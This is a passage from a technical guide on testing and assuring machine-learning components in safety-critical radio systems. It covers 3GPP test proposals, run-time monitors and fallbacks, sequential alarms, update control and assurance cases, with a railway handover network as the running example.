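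Test chambers cannot reproduce all 24 clusters of reflections in the full channel model, so RAN4 has been considering versions with six. Rohde & Schwarz, which makes test equipment, found that accuracy differed by about 1 per cent at most between the full and simplified models. Its competitor Keysight found that average accuracy was better on the simplified channels, and concluded that they did not properly represent real networks. If Keysight is right, a device would score better in the chamber than it does in service. RAN4 planned to decide on the simplified versions at its next meeting.

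### Positioning

The positioning agreement reuses an existing test of how quickly a device reports its position, with the device set to use AI. This test does not measure the accuracy of the reported position. A train control system could not rely on its safety layer to catch a wrong position, so the railway would have to test accuracy separately, including in tunnels and near large metal structures.

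### Devices that monitor their own predictions

Release 19 lets a device in service report two similarity scores to the network. The prediction score compares the channel the device predicted with the channel it later measured, and the hold score shows how well sample and hold would have done. If the prediction score drops to the level of the hold score, the neural network is no longer improving on sample and hold.

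A device with a faulty monitor could report good scores while its predictions were poor. However, RAN4 set no limit on how quickly a device must report them, according to 3GPP's *WF on [116bis][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025), and agreed in February 2026 to specify no accuracy metric in Release 19. The monitoring function is also optional, as Ericsson noted. RAN4 did not adopt any of these proposals:

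| Proposal | Companies | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On an unchanging channel, at least 90 per cent of scores stay within a tolerance | Apple | A device that always reported the same number would pass |
| The average prediction score exceeds a threshold | Qualcomm | A device could report high scores regardless of its predictions |
| The prediction score exceeds the hold score often enough | MediaTek | The same |
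| The ratio of the two scores exceeds a limit in 90 per cent of the test time | Ericsson | The ratio can be high when both scores are low |
| The device sends extra reports from which the tester calculates the scores | vivo | The tester still relies on the device's measurements |

The weakness in the fourth row comes from an observation by Qualcomm. For example, scores of 0.10 and 0.04 are both poor, but their ratio is 2.5. Ericsson also proposed testing one case in which prediction works and one in which it does not. This is the most useful of these ideas for safety, because testing a monitor only on good predictions does not show that it can detect bad ones.

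The main obstacle is that the correct score depends on what the device's receiver measured, which the tester cannot observe directly. For this reason, Apple, which had proposed the consistency test in November, argued in February against any accuracy requirement. It added that the throughput test already validates prediction. However, that test validates prediction only at the time of testing, while a monitor is meant to detect problems that appear later. A safety case that relies on the monitor therefore needs separate evidence that the monitor works, perhaps from a trial in which engineers deliberately degrade the predictions.

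### Encoders and decoders from different firms

CSI compression splits a neural network between an encoder in the device and a decoder in the base station, as Lee and Zhang explain in *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3*. 3GPP has moved these two-sided models from study into standards work, according to its *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026).

A laboratory that tests an encoder also needs a decoder, and the choice of decoder affects the result. Nokia warns that a mismatch between the two could make even a good encoder fail, while an oversimplified or well-known decoder might not reflect performance in real networks. RAN4 will therefore specify a test decoder and a matching reference encoder. Both will be transformers, the type of neural network used in large language models, but far smaller.

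3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026), from a meeting in May, list a target of at most 500,000 parameters and 8 million arithmetic operations for the encoder. A spreadsheet in the draft way forward by 3GPP (2026) gives the baseline design 277,888 parameters. The decoder's size is undecided. Apple reported that a wider decoder improved similarity by 1.8 per cent, but Rohde & Schwarz wanted to reuse existing test equipment and keep delays acceptable. The capacity of today's test equipment may therefore influence the decoder used to judge every encoder.

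At the meeting, the group also agreed on much of the common dataset. Each company will contribute 25,000 samples for every combination of settings in city, suburban and rural simulations, plus 10,000 for every combination on simpler fading profiles. The group reserves 10 per cent of the dataset for testing. The listed scenarios include no railways or tunnels, so a supplier of train radios would need additional data.

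A single model also has to handle different frequency bands and numbers of antennas. The draft includes a proposal to accept it if its average similarity is less than 5 per cent below that of separate models. This average can also hide a serious weakness, because a model that lost nothing in nine configurations and 40 per cent in the tenth would pass with an average loss of 4 per cent.

The tests will show that an encoder works with the reference decoder, but base station makers may use their own decoders. Five encoders and four decoders would make 20 pairs, and the tests would cover none of them unless a manufacturer used the reference decoder unchanged. A railway could test the pair it intends to use, since it knows both suppliers. A public network cannot easily do this because it has to accept whatever phones its customers buy. Devices and base stations may also round parameter values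 differently, and the group has yet to decide whether test equipment needs fixed, rounded values to give reproducible results.

### Models that change after passing

Nokia's delegates expect suppliers to update neural networks more often than conventional algorithms, because new radio conditions require new training data. A pass applies only to the version the laboratory tested. The delegates consider it almost impossible to test every update thoroughly before release, and suggest that devices could check new versions themselves before activating them.

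The companies discussed this in August 2025, and 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][132]NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025) contains their proposals. Apple suggested validating major updates, such as a new architecture or very different training data, before activation. Minor updates would skip this step and rely on monitoring in service. Apple also proposed running standby models in the background on live inputs, so that faults could be found before the device switched to one of them. Korea Testing Laboratory pointed out that the network also has to know when a new model takes effect, because otherwise nobody can tell which results belong to which version.

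Apple's distinction between major and minor updates is practical for phones but risky for safety-critical systems. Retraining on slightly different data might count as minor, yet the Aurora controllers described earlier behaved differently from one another on unfamiliar inputs even though they had the same training data. For the handover network, even a minor update would restart the count of clean handovers.

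In November 2025 RAN4 agreed to set no Release 19 requirements for updating or activating models. A Nokia proposal from August cites an earlier agreement to prioritise monitoring after activation as the way to check updated models. Release 19 leaves a gap, however, because it specifies no accuracy for the channel-prediction monitor. A railway can close this gap with a contract that requires the supplier to freeze the model version or provide new test evidence with each update.

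### Using a pass in a safety case

According to a draft of the study report, one aim of 3GPP's study of AI for the radio link was to prevent a device from passing its tests and then performing poorly in the field. The channel-prediction test partly serves this aim by measuring the throughput that results from a prediction, rather than the prediction alone. An assessor can accept a pass as evidence of compatibility and basic function for the tested version and conditions.

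The result does not provide a failure rate, even for the test channel. Suppose a device receives data at its maximum rate for 54 seconds of a one-minute test and nothing for the other six. It reaches 90 per cent of its maximum throughput, the same as a device that loses 10 per cent of its data evenly throughout the test. If random precoders reach no more than 41 per cent, both devices pass. In the running example, however, the six-second interruption is a failure. The sequential statistics that 3GPP uses in other tests could make the throughput estimate more reliable, but could not measure how long the gaps last.

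A railway could get more useful evidence from much the same equipment by testing on undisclosed channels measured on its line and recording the longest gap in each run. The throughput comparison would still help show whether AI prediction is worth having at all, if the tester used sample and hold as the baseline instead of random precoders.

### Plans for 6G

The 6G radio study began in August 2025 and is due to finish in May 2027. In spring 2026, Ofinno, a communications research company, described it as about one-third complete. The study is more relevant to the handover network than Release 19 is, because one of its topics is predicting the signals of whole cells, including cells at different sites, and mobile networks commonly base handover decisions on such signals. For beam prediction, 3GPP agreed in May 2026 to evaluate whether a device identifies the strongest beams and how accurately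 it reports their strength. These metrics are for comparing simulations and do not yet set a level that a product must reach.

Other proposals would make testing harder. One company's submission to 3GPP compares ways to adapt beam prediction to each cell, including one in which the device stores a separate model for every kind of cell. A laboratory that tested one of these models would learn little about the rest. According to 3GPP, the 6G plans require the system to be able to operate without AI, so operators should still have a conventional method for when a learned one performs poorly.

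## Monitoring, fallback and updates after approval

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that methods such as learn-then-test choose a setting once and leave it in use indefinitely. Along a railway, however, trees grow, timetables change and engineers retune base stations. The operator therefore needs a way to notice when the handover network gets worse, a conventional method to fall back on, and rules for installing a retrained version.

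### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes an arrangement called run-time assurance, in which conventional software supervises a component that nobody can fully verify. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, apply it to a neural network that keeps a taxiing drone on the centre line of a runway. A version for the handover network would have these parts:

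| Part | In the running example | What its developers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | The handover network | It works well enough that the fallback rarely has to take over |
| Monitor | Conventional software that checks each decision and the signal | It detects bad decisions early enough |
| Switch | Code that passes on the network's command or the fallback's | It always obeys the monitor, even if the network crashes |
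| Fallback | A handwritten rule based on signal strength | It copes with any situation in which the network may leave the train |

The standard treats the learned component's output as untrusted, so the safety argument depends on how many bad decisions the monitor misses and how long the switch to the fallback takes, not on why the component chose a station.

Suppose the handover network fails in 1 of 1,000 handovers and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those failures in time. Uncaught failures then occur in 1 of 20,000 handovers. If the monitor passes 1 per cent of all handovers to the fallback, most of them needlessly, and the fallback fails in 1 of every 200 of these, that adds another 1 failure in 20,000. The whole system just meets its target of 1 failure in 10,000 handovers, which the network alone would miss by a factor of ten.

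The monitor's 95 per cent detection rate also needs evidence. It would have to catch 59 failures in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses at most 1 in 20. At 1 failure per 1,000 handovers, collecting 59 failures takes about 59,000 handovers, roughly twice as many as testing the complete system directly. A monitor can therefore improve the link, but it doesn't shorten the test unless engineers can provoke realistic failures in a simulator.

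Timing is just as important. The claim allows an interruption of one second. If the monitor takes 500 milliseconds to recognise a bad handover and the fallback's handover takes 300 milliseconds, the railway limit, only 200 milliseconds remain. A monitor that waits a full second for confirmation cannot prevent any failures, however accurate it is. Checking the command before the radio carries it out avoids this delay, but the monitor must then assess the decision without seeing its result.

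### Hard limits on outputs

Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues (2026) argue in *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* that a learned model should not be the only means of enforcing any limit that ordinary software can check. They recommend passing each decision through a feasibility layer and keeping a conventional fallback for unfamiliar or high-risk situations.

For the handover network, the layer could reject any station that is not on the approved list for the line or whose signal is too weak to use. It also needs a rule for inaction, because checking commands alone would not detect a missing one. If the current signal stays below a set level for half a second and the network has issued no command, the fallback takes over. These rules take a few lines of code, which testers can trace and cover in the traditional way.

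In less clear-cut cases, the system needs a way to decide whether to trust the network. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers by making many slightly altered copies of each input and counting how often the network's answer stays the same. If too few answers match the original, the monitor flags the output for a human expert. On a train, the monitor could hand the decision to the fallback instead.

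Requiring more copies to agree catches more wrong outputs but also flags more correct ones. Katz and colleagues set this threshold separately for each type of answer, and found some types much easier to monitor than others. They tested the method on deliberately manipulated images. A handover network would pass this check if its copies agreed on a wrong output, for example because the training data didn't include a new tunnel.

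### Switching back and forth

A train halfway between two base stations may receive both about equally well, and small fluctuations in signal strength can then make it switch back and forth between them, which engineers call ping-pong. Each switch interrupts the link, though perhaps for less than a second.

A fallback can create ping-pong that neither method would cause alone. Suppose the network chooses station B and the handwritten rule chooses station A. The network moves the train to B, the monitor flags a weak measurement, and the fallback moves the train back to A. When the measurements recover, the network regains control and moves the train to B again. The satellite phones in the Telstra outage kept returning to the 4G network in a similar way.

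The usual remedy is to make switching in one direction harder. In He and Schumann's example, the drone changes to a second neural network only if the camera image has been poor for at least 10 seconds and that network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. Such a delay would be far too long when the system needs to abandon a bad handover decision, but it suits the return from the fallback to the neural network. The railway might even keep the fallback in control until the train has passed the next station. Switching can itself cause disturbances, which He and Schumann leave to future work.

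A minimum time between handovers also prevents ping-pong, but it can keep a train connected to a base station whose signal is fading. At 160 km/h, a train travels 222 metres during a five-second wait, so the rule needs an exception for when the current signal is about to become unusable.

### An alarm for a rising failure rate

Checks on single decisions cannot show that the failure rate has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because one failure is possible at either rate. Repeating an ordinary fixed-sample statistical test is also unsuitable. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that such repetition will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing has changed. A daily test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would produce about 18 a year.

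A sequential monitor avoids this with an e-value, as in the earlier tests, but now the bet is that the network has become bad. After each handover, the monitor multiplies a running product, which starts at 1, by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at the bad rate divided by its probability at the good rate:

after a failure: 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10

after a success: 0.999 / 0.9999 = 0.9991

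The monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes the likelihood ratio as the simplest e-value for comparing two such hypotheses. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the multiplier averages

0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × 0.9991 = 1,

so by Ville's result the product has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, however many years the monitor runs. In practice, the third failure triggers the alarm if it comes within about 2,560 handovers of the start, and the fourth does so within about 5,100.

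If the failure rate has risen to 1 in 1,000, the logarithm of the product grows on average by

0.001 × ln 10 − 0.999 × 0.0009 = 0.0014

per handover. It has to reach ln 100, or 4.605, which takes about 3,300 handovers. The exact average is nearer 3,900, because the product rises in jumps of ten and usually overshoots 100. For 100 trains that pool their results and make 20 handovers an hour each, both figures come to less than two hours. One train would need about a week of non-stop running, or nearly two weeks at 15 hours a day.

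By the time the alarm goes off, the fleet will have had about four interruptions of more than a second. On the railway, the safety layer still protects the trains, so the result may be four trains braking. If the component handled emergency calls and each failure were a lost call, four callers would have gone without help. The alarm limits how long a fault lasts, but it works by counting failures, so it cannot prevent the first ones.

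### Detecting a change after years of good service

The calculation assumes that the rate is already bad when the monitor starts. During good service, the product shrinks. After 100,000 handovers at the claimed rate, it will typically be around 10⁻²⁹, and a network that then became faulty would need about 51,000 further handovers to raise it to 100.

A common remedy is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a procedure called CUSUM. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends it to data that fit no standard distribution. Resetting gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. A threshold of 100 now guarantees only that false alarms are at least 100 handovers apart on average, which is three minutes for the fleet. The guarantee is very cautious here. If failures are independent and occur at exactly the claimed rate, false alarms are about 380,000 handovers, or 13 days,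 apart on average.

Farran keeps the lifetime limit by starting a new monitor at every handover and adding the monitors together with decreasing weights. The monitor that starts at handover t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)). After 100,000 handovers, the newest monitors have weights of about 10⁻¹⁰, so their products must reach about 10¹² before the alarm sounds.

The table applies these methods to the handover network. The failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 after 100,000 handovers:

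| Monitor | Protection against false alarms | Handovers until alarm | Fleet running time | Interruptions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product, threshold 100 | At most a 1% chance ever | 51,000 | 25 hours | 51 |
| Weighted starting times, threshold 100 | At most a 1% chance ever | 19,700 | 10 hours | 20 |
| CUSUM, threshold 100 | At least 100 handovers apart on average | 3,400 | Under 2 hours | 3 |
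| CUSUM, threshold 11 million | At least a year of fleet traffic apart on average | 11,600 | 6 hours | 12 |

The last option is probably best for this railway. A false alarm puts the whole fleet on the fallback, so one a year is tolerable, but one a fortnight might tempt staff to ignore the alarm.

### Faults that a pooled count hides

Pooling speeds up detection of faults that affect every train, but it can hide a fault in a single train. Suppose one train in the fleet of 100 has a damaged antenna and fails in 1 of every 100 handovers. The fleet's failure rate rises only to 2 in 10,000. The product grows on average only if the rate exceeds about 3.9 in 10,000, so the pooled monitor may not react for a very long time. A separate monitor for that train would need about 500 handovers to detect the fault, which takes less than two days, even with a threshold of 10,000 to allow for 100 such monitors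 running at once.

The first monitor also misses a moderate rise in the rate across the whole fleet. A second monitor tuned to a rate of 2 in 10,000 can detect it, but at that rate it needs about 120,000 handovers, or four days of fleet traffic.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can miss some systematic faults, depending on which signal it tracks. In one example, a simulated agent moves left or right and should reach the intended cell 75 per cent of the time. A wind raises this to 95 per cent for moves to the right and lowers it to 55 per cent for moves to the left. If both directions are equally common, the overall success rate is still 75 per cent, so a monitor that tracks only that rate would miss the change. A misaligned railway antenna could likewise improve reception for northbound trains and worsen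 it for southbound ones, so the monitor should record the direction of travel.

Near misses can give an earlier warning than failures. In the tail fit described earlier, about 54 of every 10,000 handovers had a gap longer than 0.4 seconds. If that share tripled, a monitor designed for such a change would detect it after about 700 handovers, or 20 minutes of fleet traffic. The operator could then investigate before many trains lost their link, although the increase in near misses would not prove that failures had become more common.

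All these monitors need the outcome of each handover, which the record of valid packets supplies within seconds. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) deals with the harder case in which outcomes arrive late and the operator has to monitor substitute measurements. This case partly applies to emergency networks, because the operator may learn that a caller never got through only from a later complaint.

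### Online conformal prediction

Online conformal methods adjust the component instead of raising an alarm. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the software changes the error margin after every prediction. It uses a nominal miss rate αₜ to set the next margin and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Zₜ),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and Zₜ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true value and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers the nominal rate, which widens the next set. According to Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, the share of misses after τ predictions is at most

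α + (α + γ)/(γτ),

no matter how conditions change. With a target of 5 per cent and γ = 0.01, the limit after 1,000 predictions is 5.6 per cent.

This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it covers only the average miss rate. Suppose the software predicts signal strength on easy open track and makes 1,000 predictions without a miss. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so αₜ rises from 0.05 to 0.55 and the margin shrinks. The train then enters a tunnel where the predictions are far too optimistic. Each miss lowers αₜ by only 0.0095, so the sets can miss 58 times in a row before αₜ falls below zero and the set expands to include every possible value. At ten predictions a second, the margins are wrong for nearly six seconds. The overall share of misses is 58 in 1,058, or 5.5 per cent, which is within the guarantee.

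Strict targets cause the opposite problem. With a target of 1 in 10,000 and the same step size, a miss at the start pushes αₜ so far below zero that about the next 9,900 sets include every possible value, which makes them always correct but useless for making decisions.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, criticise the long-run average miss rate because it ensures neither reliability at any given time nor informative prediction sets. A program could meet a 5 per cent target by returning every possible value 95 per cent of the time and an empty set otherwise. They instead measure how far the miss rate is from its target at each step, and rebuild the calibration data when they detect a change. Their guarantees require independent data, but successive measurements on a train are not independent.

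Fang proves that no useful method can guarantee each prediction under unknown shifts, because the software must fix the set before the change becomes visible. Fang's method keeps the average probability of a miss below the target at all times, with a chosen confidence. A version limited to recent predictions can reveal a bad week that a lifetime average would hide, but it needs long windows to give informative sets. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) examines another drawback, the extra cumulative error that a long-run constraint can cause. For a train, an online margin may make predictions more useful between tests, but meeting the one-second limit still requires the monitor and the fallback.

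### Activation and fallback in 5G

3GPP has standardised how a device and a base station turn AI functions on and off. 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), a draft change to the general description of the 5G radio network, distinguishes a supported function, which the device has, from an applicable one, which it is ready to run, and an activated one, which is already enabled. For beam prediction on the device, 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* sets out this procedure:

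1. The device tells the base station which functions it supports.
2. The base station sends a configuration, which may include an identifier for conditions on the network's side.
3. The device checks whether it has a suitable model and reports which functions are applicable.
4. If the configuration calls for periodic reports, the device activates the function itself. For other reports, the base station sends a command.
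5. If the function later becomes inapplicable, the device informs the base station, which should deactivate or release it.

The last step is weak for a safety function. The device does not turn the function off itself, even if it detects that its model no longer suits the conditions. Its message has to cross the radio link that the model may be degrading. Also, "should" in a standard is only a recommendation. Changing base stations adds delay, because the device completes the handover before reporting to the new station which functions apply. A railway would want the train's radio to switch to the fallback itself and report afterwards.

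The base station also starts performance monitoring and decides how to respond to the results. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, a survey by Huang, Wen and Li (2025), describes three ways for a device to report on channel prediction. The device can send the similarity score, both the predicted and the measured channel, or a one-bit warning after the score has stayed below a threshold for N checks in a row. The network can then send a small update, restore an earlier model or return to conventional reporting.

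The one-bit warning saves capacity but has no lifetime limit on false alarms. If a healthy model falls below the threshold in 10 per cent of independent checks and N is 3, the device will send about nine false warnings in 10,000 checks. A model that alternated between good and bad scores would never trigger a warning. Huang and colleagues also note that a weak signal can lower the score when nothing is wrong with the model, and replacing the model would not help then. Because Release 19 sets no accuracy requirement for these scores, a railway would have to test the monitor.

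The handover network would probably run on the network side, where 3GPP specifies less. 3GPP lists mobility optimisation as a use of AI in the radio access network, but treats the models as outside its scope. It also states that base stations do not exchange model performance data over the network's standard interfaces. If two suppliers provide the stations along a line, the railway will need its own way to collect handover results from both.

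### Running in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a learned component receives live inputs and makes decisions, but a conventional method stays in control. 3GPP (2024) includes a related step called inference emulation, in which the operator examines a model's behaviour before deployment. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses shadow mode to collect field evidence and keeps a separate record for each situation, such as rain at night. If the system assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a given situation, the result counts as 0.8 of a trial for that situation.

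For the handover network, shadow mode can show how often the hard limits reject a command and how often the monitor would raise a false alarm. It shows the outcome of the network's choice only when the conventional rule chooses the same station at the same moment, because the train follows the conventional rule.

That can still save much of the live testing. Suppose the two agree in 95 per cent of handovers. The team can allot half of the target failure rate to handovers where they agree and half to those where they disagree, computing each bound at 97.5 per cent confidence as in the tunnel example. It then needs about 70,000 handovers in which the two agree and none fails, which the fleet collects in less than three days without giving the network control. It also needs about 3,700 clean handovers in which they disagree and the network has control, so live tests of untried decisions fall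 from 30,000 to 3,700.

The calculation has two weaknesses. Three days of traffic cover only one season, so the shadow trial should last much longer than the arithmetic requires. Once the network has control, its earlier choices lead trains into situations that the conventional rule would have avoided, so the share of disagreements may change. The team should first let the network control a few trains and then measure that share again.

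### Which changes void the evidence

Updates and changes on the line affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence the team must renew | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, including a small update | Failure count, proofs about the network, missed-detection rate of the monitor | Hazard analysis, test plan, tests of the fallback |
| Rounding the weights or changing the processor | The same, unless the outputs are provably identical | The same |
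| New monitor threshold or fallback rule | Failure rate of the whole system, switching time | Failure count for the network alone |
| New antenna, timetable or base station software | Results for the affected conditions | Results for other conditions, if the team recorded them separately |

The first row includes the few-kilobyte updates that Huang and colleagues describe, which adjust only some layers of a model. The monitor needs new tests because a retrained network may make different kinds of mistakes.

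The team can reuse some evidence from the old version by comparing its decisions with the new version's. If the old version fails in at most 1 of 20,000 handovers and the new one decides differently in at most 1 of 20,000, the new failure rate should be no more than 1 in 10,000. Replaying about 74,000 recorded situations and getting the same decision every time would support the second figure at 97.5 per cent confidence. An update worth installing will usually change more decisions than this. In that case, the team can repeat the shadow-mode calculation with the old version in place of the conventional rule, and concentrate live tests on the decisions that differ.

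### Pre-agreed change plans

Full approval of every update could take so long that operators keep a network they know to be outdated. A change plan lets the certifying body approve the update procedure in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. In each plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks.

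A plan for the handover network might allow retraining on new recordings from the same line, with the same inputs and architecture. Each new version would first have to pass the proofs and the replay, then run in shadow mode, and then control ten trains. If it disagreed with the old version in 5 per cent of handovers, those trains would need about 25 days to collect the 3,700 live tests. The old version would stay on board so an alarm could restore it without a download. A new type of input, a new line or a failed test would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

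The plan must also limit the total risk from repeated approvals, which grows with every version tested. The team can give the kth version an allowance of 5 per cent divided by k(k + 1), the same weights that Farran uses for starting times. The allowances never total more than 5 per cent. Under the zero-failure rule, the third version would need about 55,000 clean handovers and the twentieth about 90,000, compared with 30,000 for a single approval.

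## Writing the assurance case

The team that wants to put the handover network into service now has a hazard analysis, a failure target, some proofs, a test report and a design for the monitor and fallback. Even if each document is sound, there can be gaps between them, for example if the tests and the proofs cover different software versions. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It explains how the documents fit together so that someone outside the team can look for gaps.

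### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "at most 1 in 10,000 handovers interrupts the link for more than one second". Evidence is a record of something the team did or observed, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. An assumption is a claim that the team accepts without evidence and marks as such. Teams usually draw the case as a tree, with one top claim and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

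Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, split the step from evidence to claim in two. The first step leads to a measured claim, which describes the test result, such as "2 of 77,500 test handovers interrupted the link for more than a second". The second leads to a useful claim, which states what that result means for safety, such as "in service, at most 1 in 10,000 handovers will interrupt the link for more than a second". The useful claim follows from the measured claim only if certain conditions hold, for example that the test train resembles the other trains. Bloomfield and Rushby call these conditions side-claims, and each needs its own evidence. An assessor will probably spend more time on the side-claims than on the measured result, which is easy to check.

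They illustrate the gap with a problem from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the data came only from planes that had survived, and many of those hit in the engine had not. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes. A railway could make the same mistake if the test train sent its handover records over the link under test, because records of the worst failures might never arrive. The train should store them on board instead.

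### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) describes a University of York method in which a team builds the assurance argument as it develops the component. The method has six stages, each ending with a template argument that the team completes with its own evidence.

**Scope.** The team describes the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and takes the component's safety requirements from the hazard analysis. For the handover network, the main requirement is the limit on long interruptions. AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis is correct, so the wider safety case has to justify that assumption.

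The team translates each safety requirement into something measurable in the model. For a pedestrian detector, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a requirement that the detected box be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that fits the person. This is harder for the handover network, because it outputs a command, while the requirement concerns what happens to the link afterwards. The team could require the network to issue a command before the current signal becomes unusable, but would then have to show that timely commands prevent long interruptions.

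**Data.** The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then checks the recordings against those requirements. In one of the guidance's examples, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. The team has to look for combinations with no data and explain why those gaps are acceptable. In another example, 93.6 per cent of the patients in the training data for a kidney failure predictor were male. Railway recordings could similarly come mostly from open track.

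**Training.** Developers record why they chose this type of network and how they tuned it. They test candidate models on internal data they did not use for training.

**Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen, and each requirement needs at least one test or proof. Hawkins and colleagues want these data to test the model "to breaking point", so the data should include many difficult cases. But a statistical bound requires a test set in which each kind of handover is as common as it is in service, so the team needs either two test sets or one in which the difficult cases are weighted by how often they occur in service.

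**Deployment.** The team tests the model inside the complete system and arranges to monitor its assumptions in service. It also keeps a log of the wrong outputs it expects and how the system responds to each. For the handover network, the log would include late or missing commands, unsuitable stations and repeated switching, each with the hard limit or fallback rule that deals with it.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published AMLAS case for a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. But AMLAS prescribes no sample size or confidence level. A team could complete every stage with 300 test handovers or with 30,000, and an assessor would have only the team's written justification for judging whether the number was enough. The guidance also concentrates on models trained in advance on labelled examples. For controllers trained by trial and error, Hawkins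 and colleagues expect its advice to be useful mainly for requirements and data.

### Recording doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposed a stricter kind of assurance case that limits the reasoning to five types of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing it with a more precise one. The lower claims should be enough to establish the one above. If they only make it likely, the argument is probably missing a claim.

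The most important addition is the duty to search for defeaters, which are reasons why part of the case may be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three kinds, which could take these forms for the handover network:

| Defeater | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The network fails too often in snow |
| Undermining | The evidence | The recorder's clock drifted, so some gaps were longer than recorded |
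| Undercutting | The reasoning | The test train has a better antenna than the rest of the fleet |

Once someone attaches a doubt to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The team can refute the doubt with evidence, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as too small to matter. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that small doubts can add up. They give the example of warnings that an automatic code checker leaves for people to review, where "10 might be OK, but not 100".

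Resolved doubts stay in the file, so an assessor can see whether the team has considered a question and how it answered. Under *Defeater Cards* (2026), a team writes down its reason whenever it dismisses a doubt. A count of resolved doubts is less informative. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of resolved doubts out of the total, such as 18 out of 20. A team could improve this score by listing easy doubts, and the two unresolved doubts might be the important ones.

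### A compact case for the handover network

Suppose one test train ran on 258 days spread over a year and made 77,500 handovers. The plan, fixed beforehand, allowed three failures, and two occurred. If handovers fail independently, this supports the target of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The case could then look like this:

| Node | Claim | Main evidence | Assumption most likely to be false |
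|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Trains on the stated line are acceptably safe when the network controls handovers | Hazard analysis and the claims below | Staff can cope with up to three interruptions a day across the fleet without making dangerous mistakes |
| Safety layer | A train almost never acts on a false or outdated message, whatever the network does | Approval of the safety layer; tests with deliberately damaged and delayed messages | The network cannot take memory or computing time from the safety layer |
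| Learned component | At most 1 in 10,000 handovers interrupts the link for more than a second | The test result and representativeness claims | Every train runs exactly the version tested |
| Test result | 2 of 77,500 handovers failed, within the planned limit | Dated test plan; complete records stored on board | Handovers fail independently |
| Representativeness | The test matches service in speed, tunnels, weather, traffic and equipment | Comparison with the timetable, weather records and equipment lists | The other 99 trains receive signals as well as the test train |
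| Monitor | If the failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000, an alarm sounds after about 11,600 fleet handovers on average | Replayed and simulated faults | Trains report every failure, including required handovers that never happened |
| Fallback | The handwritten rule copes with any situation in which the network may leave the train | Code review; tests that start from bad handovers | Those tests include the worst situations |

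The safety-layer claim does not depend on the test result. An emergency-call network has no safe state, so in its assurance case any error in the test result would directly affect the top claim.

Suppose a reviewer notices that both failures happened in snow, which fell on only three of the 258 days. The network therefore failed in 2 of about 900 snowy handovers. With joint 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is at most 1 in 125 in snow and 1 in 20,800 in other weather. If a later year had ten snowy days in 258, the weighted bound would be only 1 in 2,800, so the reviewer's doubt is justified and the claim needs to be revised.

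The team could let the fallback control handovers on snowy days and exclude snow from the claim about the network. Because the team would be choosing that restriction after seeing the failures, the old data would no longer provide a fair test of the new claim. A further 30,000 handovers on days without snow, with no failures, would provide one. The fallback would need its own tests in snow.

### The runway-detection case

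*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) presents a certification argument for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The hazard analysis allows the network to miss the runway in 1 of 10,000 approaches. Conventional software around the network tracks the runway from image to image, checks the estimated position against other navigation systems and rejects implausible results.

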